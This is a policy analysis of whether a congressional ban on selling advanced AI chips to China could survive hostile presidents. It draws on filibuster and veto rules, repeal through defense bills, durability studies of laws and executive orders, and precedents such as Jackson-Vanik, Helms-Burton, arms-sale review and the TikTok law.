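Congress repeals a law by passing another bill. The bill needs a majority in the House, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote, and a majority in the Senate. But senators can keep debating most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to stop, so a repeal usually needs 60 votes there. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote, so 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to block an override.

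Suppose Congress has permanently banned Blackwell sales to China, and a new president wants to allow them. His party holds 53 Senate seats and a House majority, and all its members vote for repeal. The repeal passes the House, but it needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so the ban stays unless at least seven senators from the other party support ending it.

Suppose instead that the president supports the ban and Congress doesn't. The House votes for repeal by 250 to 185 and the Senate by 60 to 40. He vetoes the bill, and the override falls 40 votes short in the House and seven short in the Senate.

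| Who wants repeal | What they need | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The president and majorities in both chambers | 60 senators to end debate | 41 senators |
| The president and the Senate majority, but not the House majority | A House majority as well as 60 senators | The House majority, or 41 senators |
| The president and the House majority, but not the Senate majority | 60 senators, some from the majority party | The Senate majority, or 41 senators |
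| Majorities in both chambers, but not the president | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives, once the president vetoes |

The law is safest in the last row, but it matters least there because a president who supports the ban would not license the chips anyway. A floor statute is meant to constrain a president who wants to sell them. Under such a president, its survival depends on a hostile chamber blocking repeal or, if his party controls both chambers, on 41 senators doing so.

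That last defense comes from the Senate's rules, not the Constitution. Posner and Vermeule treat the debate rule as a real case of entrenchment, since the Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next and contain protections against being changed. But Senate majorities have got around it. In 2013 a majority reinterpreted the rule so that 51 votes could end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 another did the same for Supreme Court nominations. A majority that cared enough about a repeal could do this for legislation, although the change would still apply after it lost power.

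Certain budget bills are an exception and need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate can exclude from them any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A president who wanted to allow chip sales to China might argue that repealing the ban would affect the budget, because the Treasury collects 25 percent on such sales. That argument would probably fail because the ban exists for national security.

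### Repeal inside the defense bill

A repeal can also succeed with fewer real supporters if its backers attach it to a bill that the ban's defenders don't want to block. The annual defense bill (the NDAA) is the obvious choice. Suppose 45 senators would vote against a separate bill to permit Blackwell sales, which is enough to stop it. If negotiators put the same provision into the final NDAA, those 45 would have to hold up the whole bill, including its provisions on military pay and construction, to save a chip control. Some would vote for the bill despite their objections.

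The provision might not look like a repeal. Congress could keep the ban but raise the April bill's upper TPP threshold from 21,000 to 40,000, which is above the B200's score, and adjust the density test to match. The department could then license that chip.

A veto is also less useful against a defense bill. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A president who supported the chip ban might therefore sign a defense bill that weakened it. The pressure to sign also helps the ban's supporters when they add provisions.

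Congress has repealed sanctions through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA for fiscal 2020 included the Caesar Act, which authorized sanctions on foreigners who did business with Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. The Caesar Act lasted six years, through two changes of president. Congress repealed it in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, a year after Assad fell, when President Trump wanted the sanctions lifted. Trump signed both NDAAs.

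Congress can also make a statute ineffective without repealing it. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that can't repeal the bicycle ban, so it orders the park police to concentrate on litter. For chips, Congress could add a line to an annual spending bill forbidding the Commerce Department to spend any money enforcing a particular control. The control would still be law, but exporters would know that nobody was enforcing it.

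### How long laws and programs last

A determined majority in a later Congress could repeal a law, but most majorities never try. A law can become hard to remove without any formal protection, because people arrange their affairs around it, officials build careers on it, and its beneficiaries organize to defend it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which courts forbid.

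Federal programs are nonetheless less permanent than their reputation suggests. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that restructuring and termination were common. Their research covered all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered and ended programs more often after control passed from one party to the other, and terminations spiked in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

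The numbers describe programs, which need money every year. A chip ban needs money only for licensing and enforcement staff, so it is less exposed to budget cuts, but Congress can still amend it. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant laws Congress amends. They found that laws were less durable when different parties had shared control of government at enactment, or when the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Laws from strong, unified coalitions lasted longer in their original form. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected how long laws lasted unamended.

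This doesn't clearly predict whether the 2026 chip bills would last. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers as Congress negotiated the bills, which by this measure should help them survive. But the main disagreement was between Congress and a president of the same party, which a measure of party control doesn't capture. Amendments can also strengthen a law, but a Congress that lengthened the 18-month ban would count as having changed the original bargain, just like one that ended it.

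The longest record of outright repeals is the database that Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled for *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, which covers major repeals over more than 130 years. Repeals jumped when the majority party was united and had just come to power after a long time in the minority. Ragusa and Birkhead's main example, in an article for LSE (2015), is 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after decades of mostly Democratic control. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's ideological cohesion raised the probability of repeal in 1995 by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. Greater cohesion made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers for the past decade.

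A tripled probability can still be low, and the figure comes from a statistical model rather than a count of repeals. But the pattern makes sense, because a party that has spent years out of power has many laws it wants to repeal, while one in charge for a decade has either repealed those laws already or learned that it can't. Control of Congress now changes hands often, so few new majorities want to repeal as many laws as the 1995 majority did.

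Even a united party with a list of laws to repeal can fail to repeal them. *Congress in Reverse*, a later book by Ragusa and Birkhead, opens with the Republican attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. House and Senate Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against it over six years. In 2017 their party controlled the presidency and both chambers but still failed to repeal most of it. Republicans used the budget procedure, so they needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes, but they fell short because three of their own senators voted no.

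Millions of people would have lost health coverage if that repeal had passed, and a chip ban has no such constituency. Each American gains a little security from the ban, while its costs fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists. But members of Congress who voted to repeal it would be on record as voting to sell China better chips, and their opponents would bring that up at the next election. Fear of that attack may protect the ban better than any organized group of beneficiaries could, as long as hostility to China remains popular with voters.

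### How long executive orders last

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but later presidents never formally revoked about three quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined both the fixed characteristics of orders and the politics around them to explain why some orders last and others don't. She found that presidents are more likely to revoke orders from predecessors whose policy views they don't share.

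Politics affects the revocation of executive orders less than one might expect. On average, an order issued between 1937 and 2020 had about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance was roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. A single order that Reagan signed in 1986 distorts the totals because it accounts for nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data. It revoked more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

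The studies count amendments for laws, cuts and terminations for programs, and formal revocations for executive orders, so they don't show that orders are nearly as durable as laws. Many orders also survive because nobody cares about them anymore. For example, an order that set up a commission in 1952 can remain unrevoked indefinitely without constraining a president.

A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders alone, but needs Congress to repeal a law. After taking office in 2017, Trump revoked eleven of Barack Obama's executive orders and amended two more, and in January 2025 he revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. But in 2017 he and a Congress controlled by his own party failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act.

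Whether an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked about 30 percent of ordinary orders but only 21 percent of those that directly sell, move or assign government property or staff. Reversing an order like that may accomplish little, because the land has already been sold or the equipment scrapped. A chip restriction is more like an ordinary order, because it works only as long as officials keep refusing licenses.

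### Two older laws aimed at China

Congress has twice passed technology controls on China that lasted through several presidencies. It passed the first after Chinese troops killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. President George H. W. Bush had already suspended arms sales on his own authority. Congress put that suspension into section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, which Bush signed in February 1990. The law also suspended exports of police equipment, launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, and nuclear cooperation.

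The law let the president lift any of these measures by reporting to Congress that doing so was in the national interest. Bush and Bill Clinton used this power to let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets. In 1998 Clinton cleared the way for nuclear cooperation. Obama made a narrow exception in 2010 so that C-130 cargo planes could help with oil spills in Chinese waters. But no president fully lifted the suspensions on arms sales and police equipment, and no Congress repealed them. Both were still in force when Biden left office in January 2025, after nearly 35 years.

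The second law, the NDAA for fiscal 1999, is the one Khawam cites as a precedent for the chip bills. Clinton had moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department in 1996. Congress then investigated whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets while launching satellites there, and moved satellites back to the State Department's controls. Clinton objected to the transfer but signed the bill in October 1998.

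George W. Bush left the controls in place. Obama wanted to loosen them as part of a wider reform of export rules. The executive decides most of what the munitions list contains, so he could loosen controls on many other items by regulation. But the 1998 law required satellites to stay on the list, so he needed Congress to change the law. It did so in the NDAA for fiscal 2013, which gave the president back the power to decide how to control most commercial satellites but kept the bar on exporting them to China. Obama signed it in January 2013, and the Commerce Department took over export controls on most communications satellites the following year.

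The 1998 law therefore worked as a floor statute should. It bound a president who opposed it when it passed, and it later stopped another from changing the rule without Congress. Congress loosened the restriction after 14 years, using the same kind of bill that had created it, but left the part aimed at China in place. The manufacturers had been complaining about lost sales to friendly countries, and Congress could address that complaint without conceding anything to China.

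Two laws are a small sample, and both restrict a country that few members of Congress want to be seen helping. They also lasted for different reasons. The Tiananmen law let presidents lift its measures one at a time, so a president who wanted a particular satellite launched did not need to get the law changed. The satellite law did not let the president move satellites off the munitions list, so anyone who wanted that had to persuade Congress. The April text of AI OVERWATCH is closer to the satellite law, since it contains no waiver for the fastest chips. If Congress made such a ban permanent, Nvidia and any president who wanted the sales would have to wait for the thresholds to unlock or seek a change in the law, which they could do each year through the defense bill.

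## Waivers, certifications and congressional review

Most American laws that restrict dealings with foreign countries, including the Tiananmen law, provide a way to relax the restriction. Congress may let the president waive a restriction, let officials lift it once they certify that certain conditions are met, or require notice of a decision so that lawmakers have time to object.

### Waivers and certifications

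A waiver lets the president set aside a legal requirement without anyone else's agreement if he makes a particular finding and reports it to Congress.

The wording of a waiver determines how strong a claim the president must make to use it. Under the Tiananmen law, the president had to cite only the "national interest". The Arms Export Control Act, which governs sales of American weapons abroad, bans arms for governments that sponsor terrorism unless the president finds a sale "essential" to national security. The president judges whether each standard is met, although the second sounds stricter.

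Congress can limit a waiver more effectively by capping the amount it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) explains that the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 lets the president override the usual rules on arms sales, but only for at most $750 million of cash sales a year, and $500 million to any one country. A chip law could similarly cap a waiver at a fixed total of TPP a year, and the floor would still apply to everything above the cap.

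In a certification, an official states that a condition has been met. AI OVERWATCH relies on certifications for chips like the H200. A certification constrains an official most when someone else could show that it is false. An official who favors a sale can honestly certify that it "will not harm national security", because that is a forecast. Certifying that the buyer has not supported China's military is a factual claim, which others can check against evidence. The Defense Department lists the Chinese technology company Tencent as a Chinese military company, as Khawam points out, so a Commerce official who certified a sale to Tencent would be contradicting another department in writing.

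The contradiction would be embarrassing, but it might not stop the sale. Section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people generally use to challenge federal agencies in court. If Congress put the certifications in the Export Control Reform Act and kept the exemption, a critic with proof that one was false would probably have to take it to a congressional committee instead of a judge.

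### Why the president can veto a disapproval

When a law requires notice, the executive tells Congress what it intends to do and then waits. For most large arms sales the wait is 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of five other close partners. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval in that time, the sale can't go ahead. The House text of AI OVERWATCH copies this procedure.

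Congress used to have a much stronger power of review. From 1974 it could stop a major arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. Under the trade law of the same period, a single chamber could cancel some presidential decisions.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, and the House then voted to reverse their decision. The law allowed both actions, but the Court held that the House vote was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the vote was an act of legislation because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, and that the Constitution requires both chambers to pass legislation and present it to the president, who may veto it. Justice Byron White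 dissented, arguing that Congress had delegated broad powers in nearly 200 laws on the understanding that it could reverse particular decisions.

Congress rewrote the arms law in 1986 and the trade law in 1990 to require joint resolutions. A resolution of disapproval is now an ordinary bill with a faster timetable. If the president vetoes a resolution against an arms sale, 34 senators can sustain the veto and allow the sale to proceed.

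The change affected an arms sale within months. In April 1986 President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoons, and several hundred shoulder-fired Stingers. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House 356 to 62. Before *Chadha*, votes like these would have stopped the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution, promised to leave out the Stingers, and won when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

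### Fifty years of arms sales review

Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval in the history of arms sales review, and none has blocked a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) found 274 up to May 2022, including 172 concurrent resolutions, the older kind. One joint resolution became law in 1985 and led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

The Senate's special rules let supporters of a resolution force it out of committee after ten days and limit debate to ten hours. A simple majority can therefore pass it, so the filibuster does not explain this record. The House has no equivalent way to force a resolution out of its Foreign Affairs Committee, so the majority on that committee can block it by not acting on it.

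The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this in May 2019 for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion, citing threats from Iran. The Senate voted 53 to 45 against the first two and 51 to 45 against the other 20 as a group, according to TRT World's *US Senate rejects Saudi arms sales in rebuke to Trump*. The House passed three of the resolutions, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Eliot Engel, the Democratic chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that two months after the declaration no weapons had shipped and many did not yet exist (TRT World's *US House votes to block sale of weapons to Saudi Arabia*).

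Administrations of both parties have used the emergency power more often since then. Biden's secretary of state used it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, and twice for Israel in December 2023. The next secretary of state, Marco Rubio, used it in 2025 to send Israel about $4 billion of munitions, including more than 35,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each (Arms Control Association, *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale*, 2025). During the war with Iran in March 2026, Rubio approved at least $16.5 billion in sales to the Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan under the same power. In May, he used it to approve nearly $9 billion more for Israel and three Gulf states (Bloomberg Government, *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States*, 2026).

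A war is a better reason for haste than Pompeo had in 2019, but the haste was still hard to explain, because skipping a 30-day wait saves little time when manufacturers still have to build the weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* cites Representative Gregory Meeks, now the committee's senior Democrat, who said that only one of the items in the March sales to the three Arab states was available for export.

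Khawam concludes that AI OVERWATCH is right to leave out an emergency waiver for the fastest chips. He sees no plausible emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, whereas an ally under attack may need missiles within days.

### Informal holds

Defenders of arms sales review argue that Congress influences sales mainly before the formal notice arrives, rather than through votes. Since 1976 the executive has told the two foreign affairs committees about major sales in confidence before giving formal notice, now usually 20 to 40 days ahead. The chair or senior minority member of either committee can then place a "hold", and the State Department has generally not gone ahead until it has answered the objection.

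Committee review can change the arms sales a president proposes. Committee members ask who will use the weapons and can request different terms, and the administration can drop a sale without publicly insulting the buyer. Khawam adds that the executive tolerates committee holds on sales partly because it fears that Congress would otherwise pass stricter laws.

A proposed sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan shows how this pressure can work outside the formal procedure. In March 2016 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected an attempt to bring a disapproval resolution to the floor. But members of Congress objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept in time, and the offer expired in May without a sale.

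It is hard to know how often this happens, because the consultations are confidential and a sale that never reaches formal notice leaves little public record. Failures are easier to count. In February 2025 the Trump administration notified Congress of a large package of bombs and missiles for Israel despite a hold by Meeks. Khawam puts the package at $8 billion and a Reuters report puts it at $7.4 billion (The Standard's *Trump administration backs big arms sales to Israel defying Congress*). In May the administration ignored a second Meeks hold, on arms for the Emirates. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called this a serious blow to one of the few practical tools Congress had. In early 2026 Meeks received one hour's warning before the formal notice of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump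 WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

A hold has no legal force, so when an administration ignores one, Congress can only respond with a resolution that the president can veto. In April 2026 the Senate voted on two such resolutions about sales to Israel. Forty senators voted to block a sale of bulldozers, and 36 voted to block a sale of bombs.

Holds would probably be even weaker for chips. The Commerce Department has no comparable tradition of consulting the committees on individual chip licenses, and AI OVERWATCH does not create one. Congress would also have less time to act. It can stop an arms sale by ordinary legislation until the weapons are delivered, which may take years, but a company with H200s in stock could ship them soon after getting its license.

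### China's trade status, 1980 to 2001

Congress has also tried to control a concession to China through annual review. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress aimed it at the Soviet Union, which in 1972 had begun charging educated citizens, many of them Jews, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars for permission to leave.

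The amendment gave presidents two ways to grant normal tariffs. A president could certify that a country did not restrict emigration. Or he could waive the condition for a year if he found that this would promote free emigration and reported that he had received assurances about the country's future practices. Congress had to approve the first trade agreement with each country, but after that the waiver continued every year unless Congress disapproved.

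Presidents used waivers for China, so they never had to declare that it let its people leave freely. Jimmy Carter issued the first waiver in October 1979, normal US tariffs on Chinese goods began in February 1980, and presidents renewed the waiver every year through 2001.

The review attracted little attention until the killings at Tiananmen, which took place days after President George H. W. Bush had recommended the 1989 renewal. The House voted each year from 1990 to 1992 to end China's status, but the Senate never took a final vote. Dumbaugh (1998), in *China’s Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*, shows that the more serious challenge came from two bills that would have kept normal tariffs but added human rights conditions. Both chambers passed both bills, and Bush vetoed them in 1992. The House voted to override the vetoes by 357 to 61 and 345 to 74, but the Senate votes of 60 to 38 and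 59 to 40 were six and seven short of the required two-thirds.

Bill Clinton took office the next year and imposed conditions himself, by executive order. China would have to make progress on prisoners, Tibet and foreign broadcasts, among other things, to keep its status after mid-1994. Representative Nancy Pelosi and Senator George Mitchell, who were sponsoring bills to the same effect, said the order made their legislation unnecessary. In 1994, about a year after issuing the order, Clinton dropped its other conditions and renewed the waiver on the emigration test alone.

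Later attempts to end the waiver failed. The House defeated the 1994 resolution by 356 to 75, and in 2000 Congress agreed to give China permanent normal trade status, which took effect in January 2002. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) reports that presidents granted waivers to 25 countries under the amendment and that Congress never overturned a renewal.

The condition did hold for a while against the Soviet Union. In 1975 Moscow refused normal tariffs on those terms, which it considered interference in its domestic affairs, and no president issued a waiver until December 1990. A president could not supply the required assurances alone because they depended partly on the other government. With China, members of Congress seldom objected to emigration policy. They objected to arrests, prison labor, weapons sales and the trade deficit, none of which was part of the legal test. A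 chip law could fail in the same way if its certifications covered supplies for American customers while the main concern was the Chinese military.

### The Cuba embargo after 1996

The Helms-Burton Act comes closer to a floor statute. Presidents had maintained the embargo on Cuba under their own powers since the early 1960s. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by a Miami exile group, killing four people. Congress then passed the Act, and Clinton, who had resisted earlier versions, signed it in March. It keeps the embargo in force as it stood on 1 March 1996 until the president finds that Cuba has a transitional or democratic government.

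The embargo on Cuba that Congress codified was a set of Treasury regulations that banned most dealings with the country unless the Treasury licensed them. Successive administrations concluded that Congress had preserved the licensing power along with the bans.

Some presidents used this power to loosen restrictions on Cuba, and others used it to tighten them. Clinton widened educational travel in 1999. George W. Bush narrowed it in 2003, and in 2004 he cut Cuban Americans' family visits to one every three years. Barack Obama removed the limits on family visits and later allowed cruises and scheduled flights. In 2016 his Treasury licensed the American hotel company Starwood to run a hotel in Havana, and in 2020 Trump's Treasury told Marriott, which had bought Starwood, to stop. Trump also ended the cruises. Joe Biden restored group educational travel in 2022, and Trump ordered tighter restrictions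 again in June 2025. The Act had never prevented a president from being stricter than its terms, and in January 2026 Trump went beyond the embargo by threatening tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil.

Congress had more success when it removed the licensing power. A 2000 law barred the Treasury from licensing tourism in Cuba. Obama greatly broadened the permitted categories of travel, but he could not authorize an ordinary beach holiday, and Congress ignored his request to end the embargo.

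Helms-Burton also contained a waiver. Its Title III lets Americans sue companies that use property Cuba confiscated from them, but the president may suspend this right for six months at a time. Clinton, Bush, Obama and, at first, Trump suspended it without a break, so nobody could bring such a suit for more than two decades. Trump let the suits begin in May 2019. Biden announced a new suspension days before leaving office in January 2025, and Trump's State Department withdrew it that month.

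Congress would make a mistake if it simply codified the January 2026 regulation on the H200, because the statute would preserve the case-by-case licensing that lets a president reverse course.

### A fixed process or a fixed ban

Khawam prefers congressional review to a flat ban, partly because of the example of the Arms Export Control Act. He argues that the Act has lasted fifty years partly because it sets a procedure for presidents to propose sales without specifying in advance which sales are acceptable. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) likewise recommends the bill's review procedure because Congress has used the same one for arms sales since 1976.

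According to Khawam, supporters of a flat ban reply that review is too permissive because stopping a sale usually means overriding a veto. Chris McGuire, the former AI policy official, would ban all AI chip exports to China. He argues that no policy can allow such sales and still be enforceable and protect national security.

The record mostly supports them. The arms law has lasted so long partly because it rarely stops a president from doing anything, so presidents have little reason to seek its repeal. Jackson-Vanik outlived the Soviet Union for much the same reason. But a floor statute is supposed to keep a restriction in place, and a review procedure can survive without doing that. Congress may be more willing to overrule a president on China, which has few defenders there, than on arms sales, which mostly go to friendly governments that do have defenders. The best test is the votes of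 1992, when Congress was angrier at China than it had been in years. Large majorities passed the human rights conditions, but the president still won.

Khawam's worry about bans that outlast their reasons is still fair, and Congress could address it by changing what happens when it doesn't act. Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes requiring a joint resolution of approval for arms exports, so that a sale could proceed only if Congress approved it. This satisfies *Chadha* because both chambers vote and the president signs.

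For chips, Congress could keep the ban on Blackwell sales and promise a quick vote, without a filibuster, on any exception the president requested. The president would then need 51 senators instead of 60, which would make an outdated ban easier to relax. But a president whose party controlled both chambers could also more easily relax the ban just to get a deal with Beijing. That president would still need a majority in each chamber to vote openly for the sale, which no president has needed for an arms sale under the present law.

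## Presidents who do not enforce a law or call it unconstitutional

A president who dislikes a statute can decline to enforce it, or he can announce that part of it is unconstitutional and act as if that part did not bind him. Neither requires him to use the statute's waiver or persuade Congress to repeal it.

Prosecutors can't pursue every violation, so some non-enforcement is normal. A president goes further by announcing in advance that the government will not enforce a law against anyone. The Trump administration did this in 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation, and in the same months with an act of Congress aimed at a Chinese company.

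### The TikTok law

TikTok, a short-video app with about 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Many members of Congress feared that Beijing could use it to gather Americans' data or spread propaganda. In April 2024 the House voted 360 to 58, and the Senate 79 to 18, for a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, any company that offered the app in an app store or hosted it would owe up to $5,000 for each American user:

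$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

Congress expected a penalty of that size to make companies comply without a lawsuit. *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes the law as an attempt to rely as little as possible on the executive. The president could extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way.

ByteDance and TikTok sued, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. For about twelve hours on 19 January, it worked as Congress had planned. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut it off, and TikTok shut down its American service. That evening Oracle and Akamai restored service, apparently because Trump's team had assured them informally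 that he would protect them.

Trump took office the next day and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. In the order, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025), he complained that a deadline one day before his inauguration interfered with his ability to assess the risks and negotiate a solution. He also ruled out later penalties for what companies did in that period and told the attorney general to send them letters saying they had not broken the law. Apple and Google restored the app in February, after receiving the letters.

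Four more orders followed.

| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The law allowed Trump to wait three months, but he suspended it for a year. He never made the certification that the law required for any extension.

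The administration's legal reasoning became public in July 2025, when the Justice Department released the letters under the Freedom of Information Act. The 5 April letter to Apple, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Justice Department, 2025), cited Trump's finding that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Attorney General Pam Bondi had therefore concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" his powers in those areas.

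Rozenshtein (2025) replies in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that courts stretch a law's wording to avoid a constitutional problem only when the wording is ambiguous, and the TikTok law was clear. A president who could read such an exception into it could do the same with any law on sanctions or trade. *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, found that hardly any legal commentators had seriously defended the administration's position.

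### How it ended

Trump eventually used a power that the law did give him. The ban would end if the president determined, after consulting the relevant agencies, that TikTok had gone through a "qualified divestiture". In *Executive Order 14352* (Trump administration, 2025), issued on 25 September, he made that determination for a deal that the parties had not yet completed.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, the day before the last suspension ran out, according to Axios's *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took a combined 45 percent of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. Eight other investors took most of the rest, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* (2026).

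The ownership shares fit the law better than the rest of the deal. Congress had also forbidden any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses what users see. Critics say ByteDance still owns that algorithm and licenses it to the new company, which retrains it on American data. Trump concluded in his order that the arrangement was enough to satisfy the law, because the new company would control how the algorithm ran and American security partners would monitor it.

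In July 2026, government lawyers relaxed a separate 2022 ban on using TikTok on government devices, concluding that the administration could use the app again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

The law did have some effect, since ByteDance went from owner to minority shareholder. Beijing approved the sale, according to a White House official, although Rozenshtein had predicted in June 2025 that it would have little reason to do so if it believed Trump would never enforce the ban. The threat of enforcement may have helped, because each suspension had an end date. But Trump decided when the ban would apply and what would satisfy it, both of which Congress had passed the law to settle.

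### Why almost nobody could sue

To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. TikTok had standing to challenge the law in 2024 because the law threatened its business. When Trump stopped enforcing it, the people it was supposed to protect were harmed, but each person's injury was a small share of a national risk.

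The Supreme Court has long refused to let one person demand the prosecution of another. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a Texas mother wanted prosecutors to charge her child's father for not paying support. The Court held that she had no standing to sue, although she had a more direct interest than most. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states that wanted the federal government to arrest more immigrants also lacked standing. Members of Congress can't easily sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members claimed that a new law had weakened their votes, but the Court held that they had suffered no personal injury.

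Even a plaintiff with standing must persuade the court to review a decision not to act. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presumptively cannot review such decisions. The Court left open whether they can review a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties. Five orders suspending a whole statute may be the best example of such a policy in decades.

Two California software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, sued in March 2026, claiming that the TikTok deal was unlawful and had cost them money (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). A former employee later joined them under the name John Doe. He says he lost his job and his stock lost value because of the deal. The amended petition also alleges that Trump turned down a rival bid that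 complied with the law and was worth $6 billion more.

The challengers' *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the law's enforcement clause directs the attorney general to investigate violations, and that Trump's instruction not to enforce the law was therefore illegal. Trump's orders cite the same clause as evidence that only the attorney general may enforce the law, and they call any attempt by states or private parties to do so an encroachment on the executive.

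The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without considering any of this. It argues that a fall in share price is an injury to the company, that shareholders generally can't sue over such an injury, and that Doe's employer, not the government, ended his job. It also says the petition came too late. Challengers have 90 days to file from the action they object to. The government counts from the order of 25 September 2025, which would put the deadline at 24 December. The challengers count from 22 January 2026, when the deal closed, which would put it at 22 April.

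On 20 July the appeals court deferred the motion to the judges who will hear the whole case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), so even a win would come long after the suspensions ended.

A chip ban would have the same weakness. Nvidia could show an injury if the Commerce Department wrongly refused it a license, but a wrongly granted license would harm the country's security in general. A few plaintiffs might do better, such as an American company that could prove it went without chips because Nvidia had shipped them to China. They would still face the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

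Congress could remove that exemption and add a right to sue to the ban, but it can't give standing to people with no injury. Letting private citizens sue exporters on the government's behalf, for a share of the penalty, might work better. The False Claims Act has long allowed such suits against contractors who cheat the government, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that these citizens have standing because they are pursuing the government's claim. But the government can ask a judge to dismiss such a suit, and a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that letting private citizens sue on the government's behalf under the Act is unconstitutional.

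### The risk to companies after a change of president

The companies that kept TikTok running took a legal risk that outlasts Trump's term. Some of the letters said the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them, but Rozenshtein doubts this would bind a later administration. He also doubts the companies could defend themselves by saying officials had told them it was legal. Judges usually accept that defense from unsophisticated people who faced an unclear law, not from giant companies with expert lawyers. Akamai warned its investors in February 2025 that there was "no assurance" it would escape liability.

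The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so for conduct in January 2025 it has until January 2030, about a year after the next president takes office. Rozenshtein points out that in the meantime the unpaid penalties give the White House leverage over these companies in every other matter. The companies went ahead anyway, and a prosecution looks unlikely because any president who brought one would be punishing companies for relying on an attorney general's letter.

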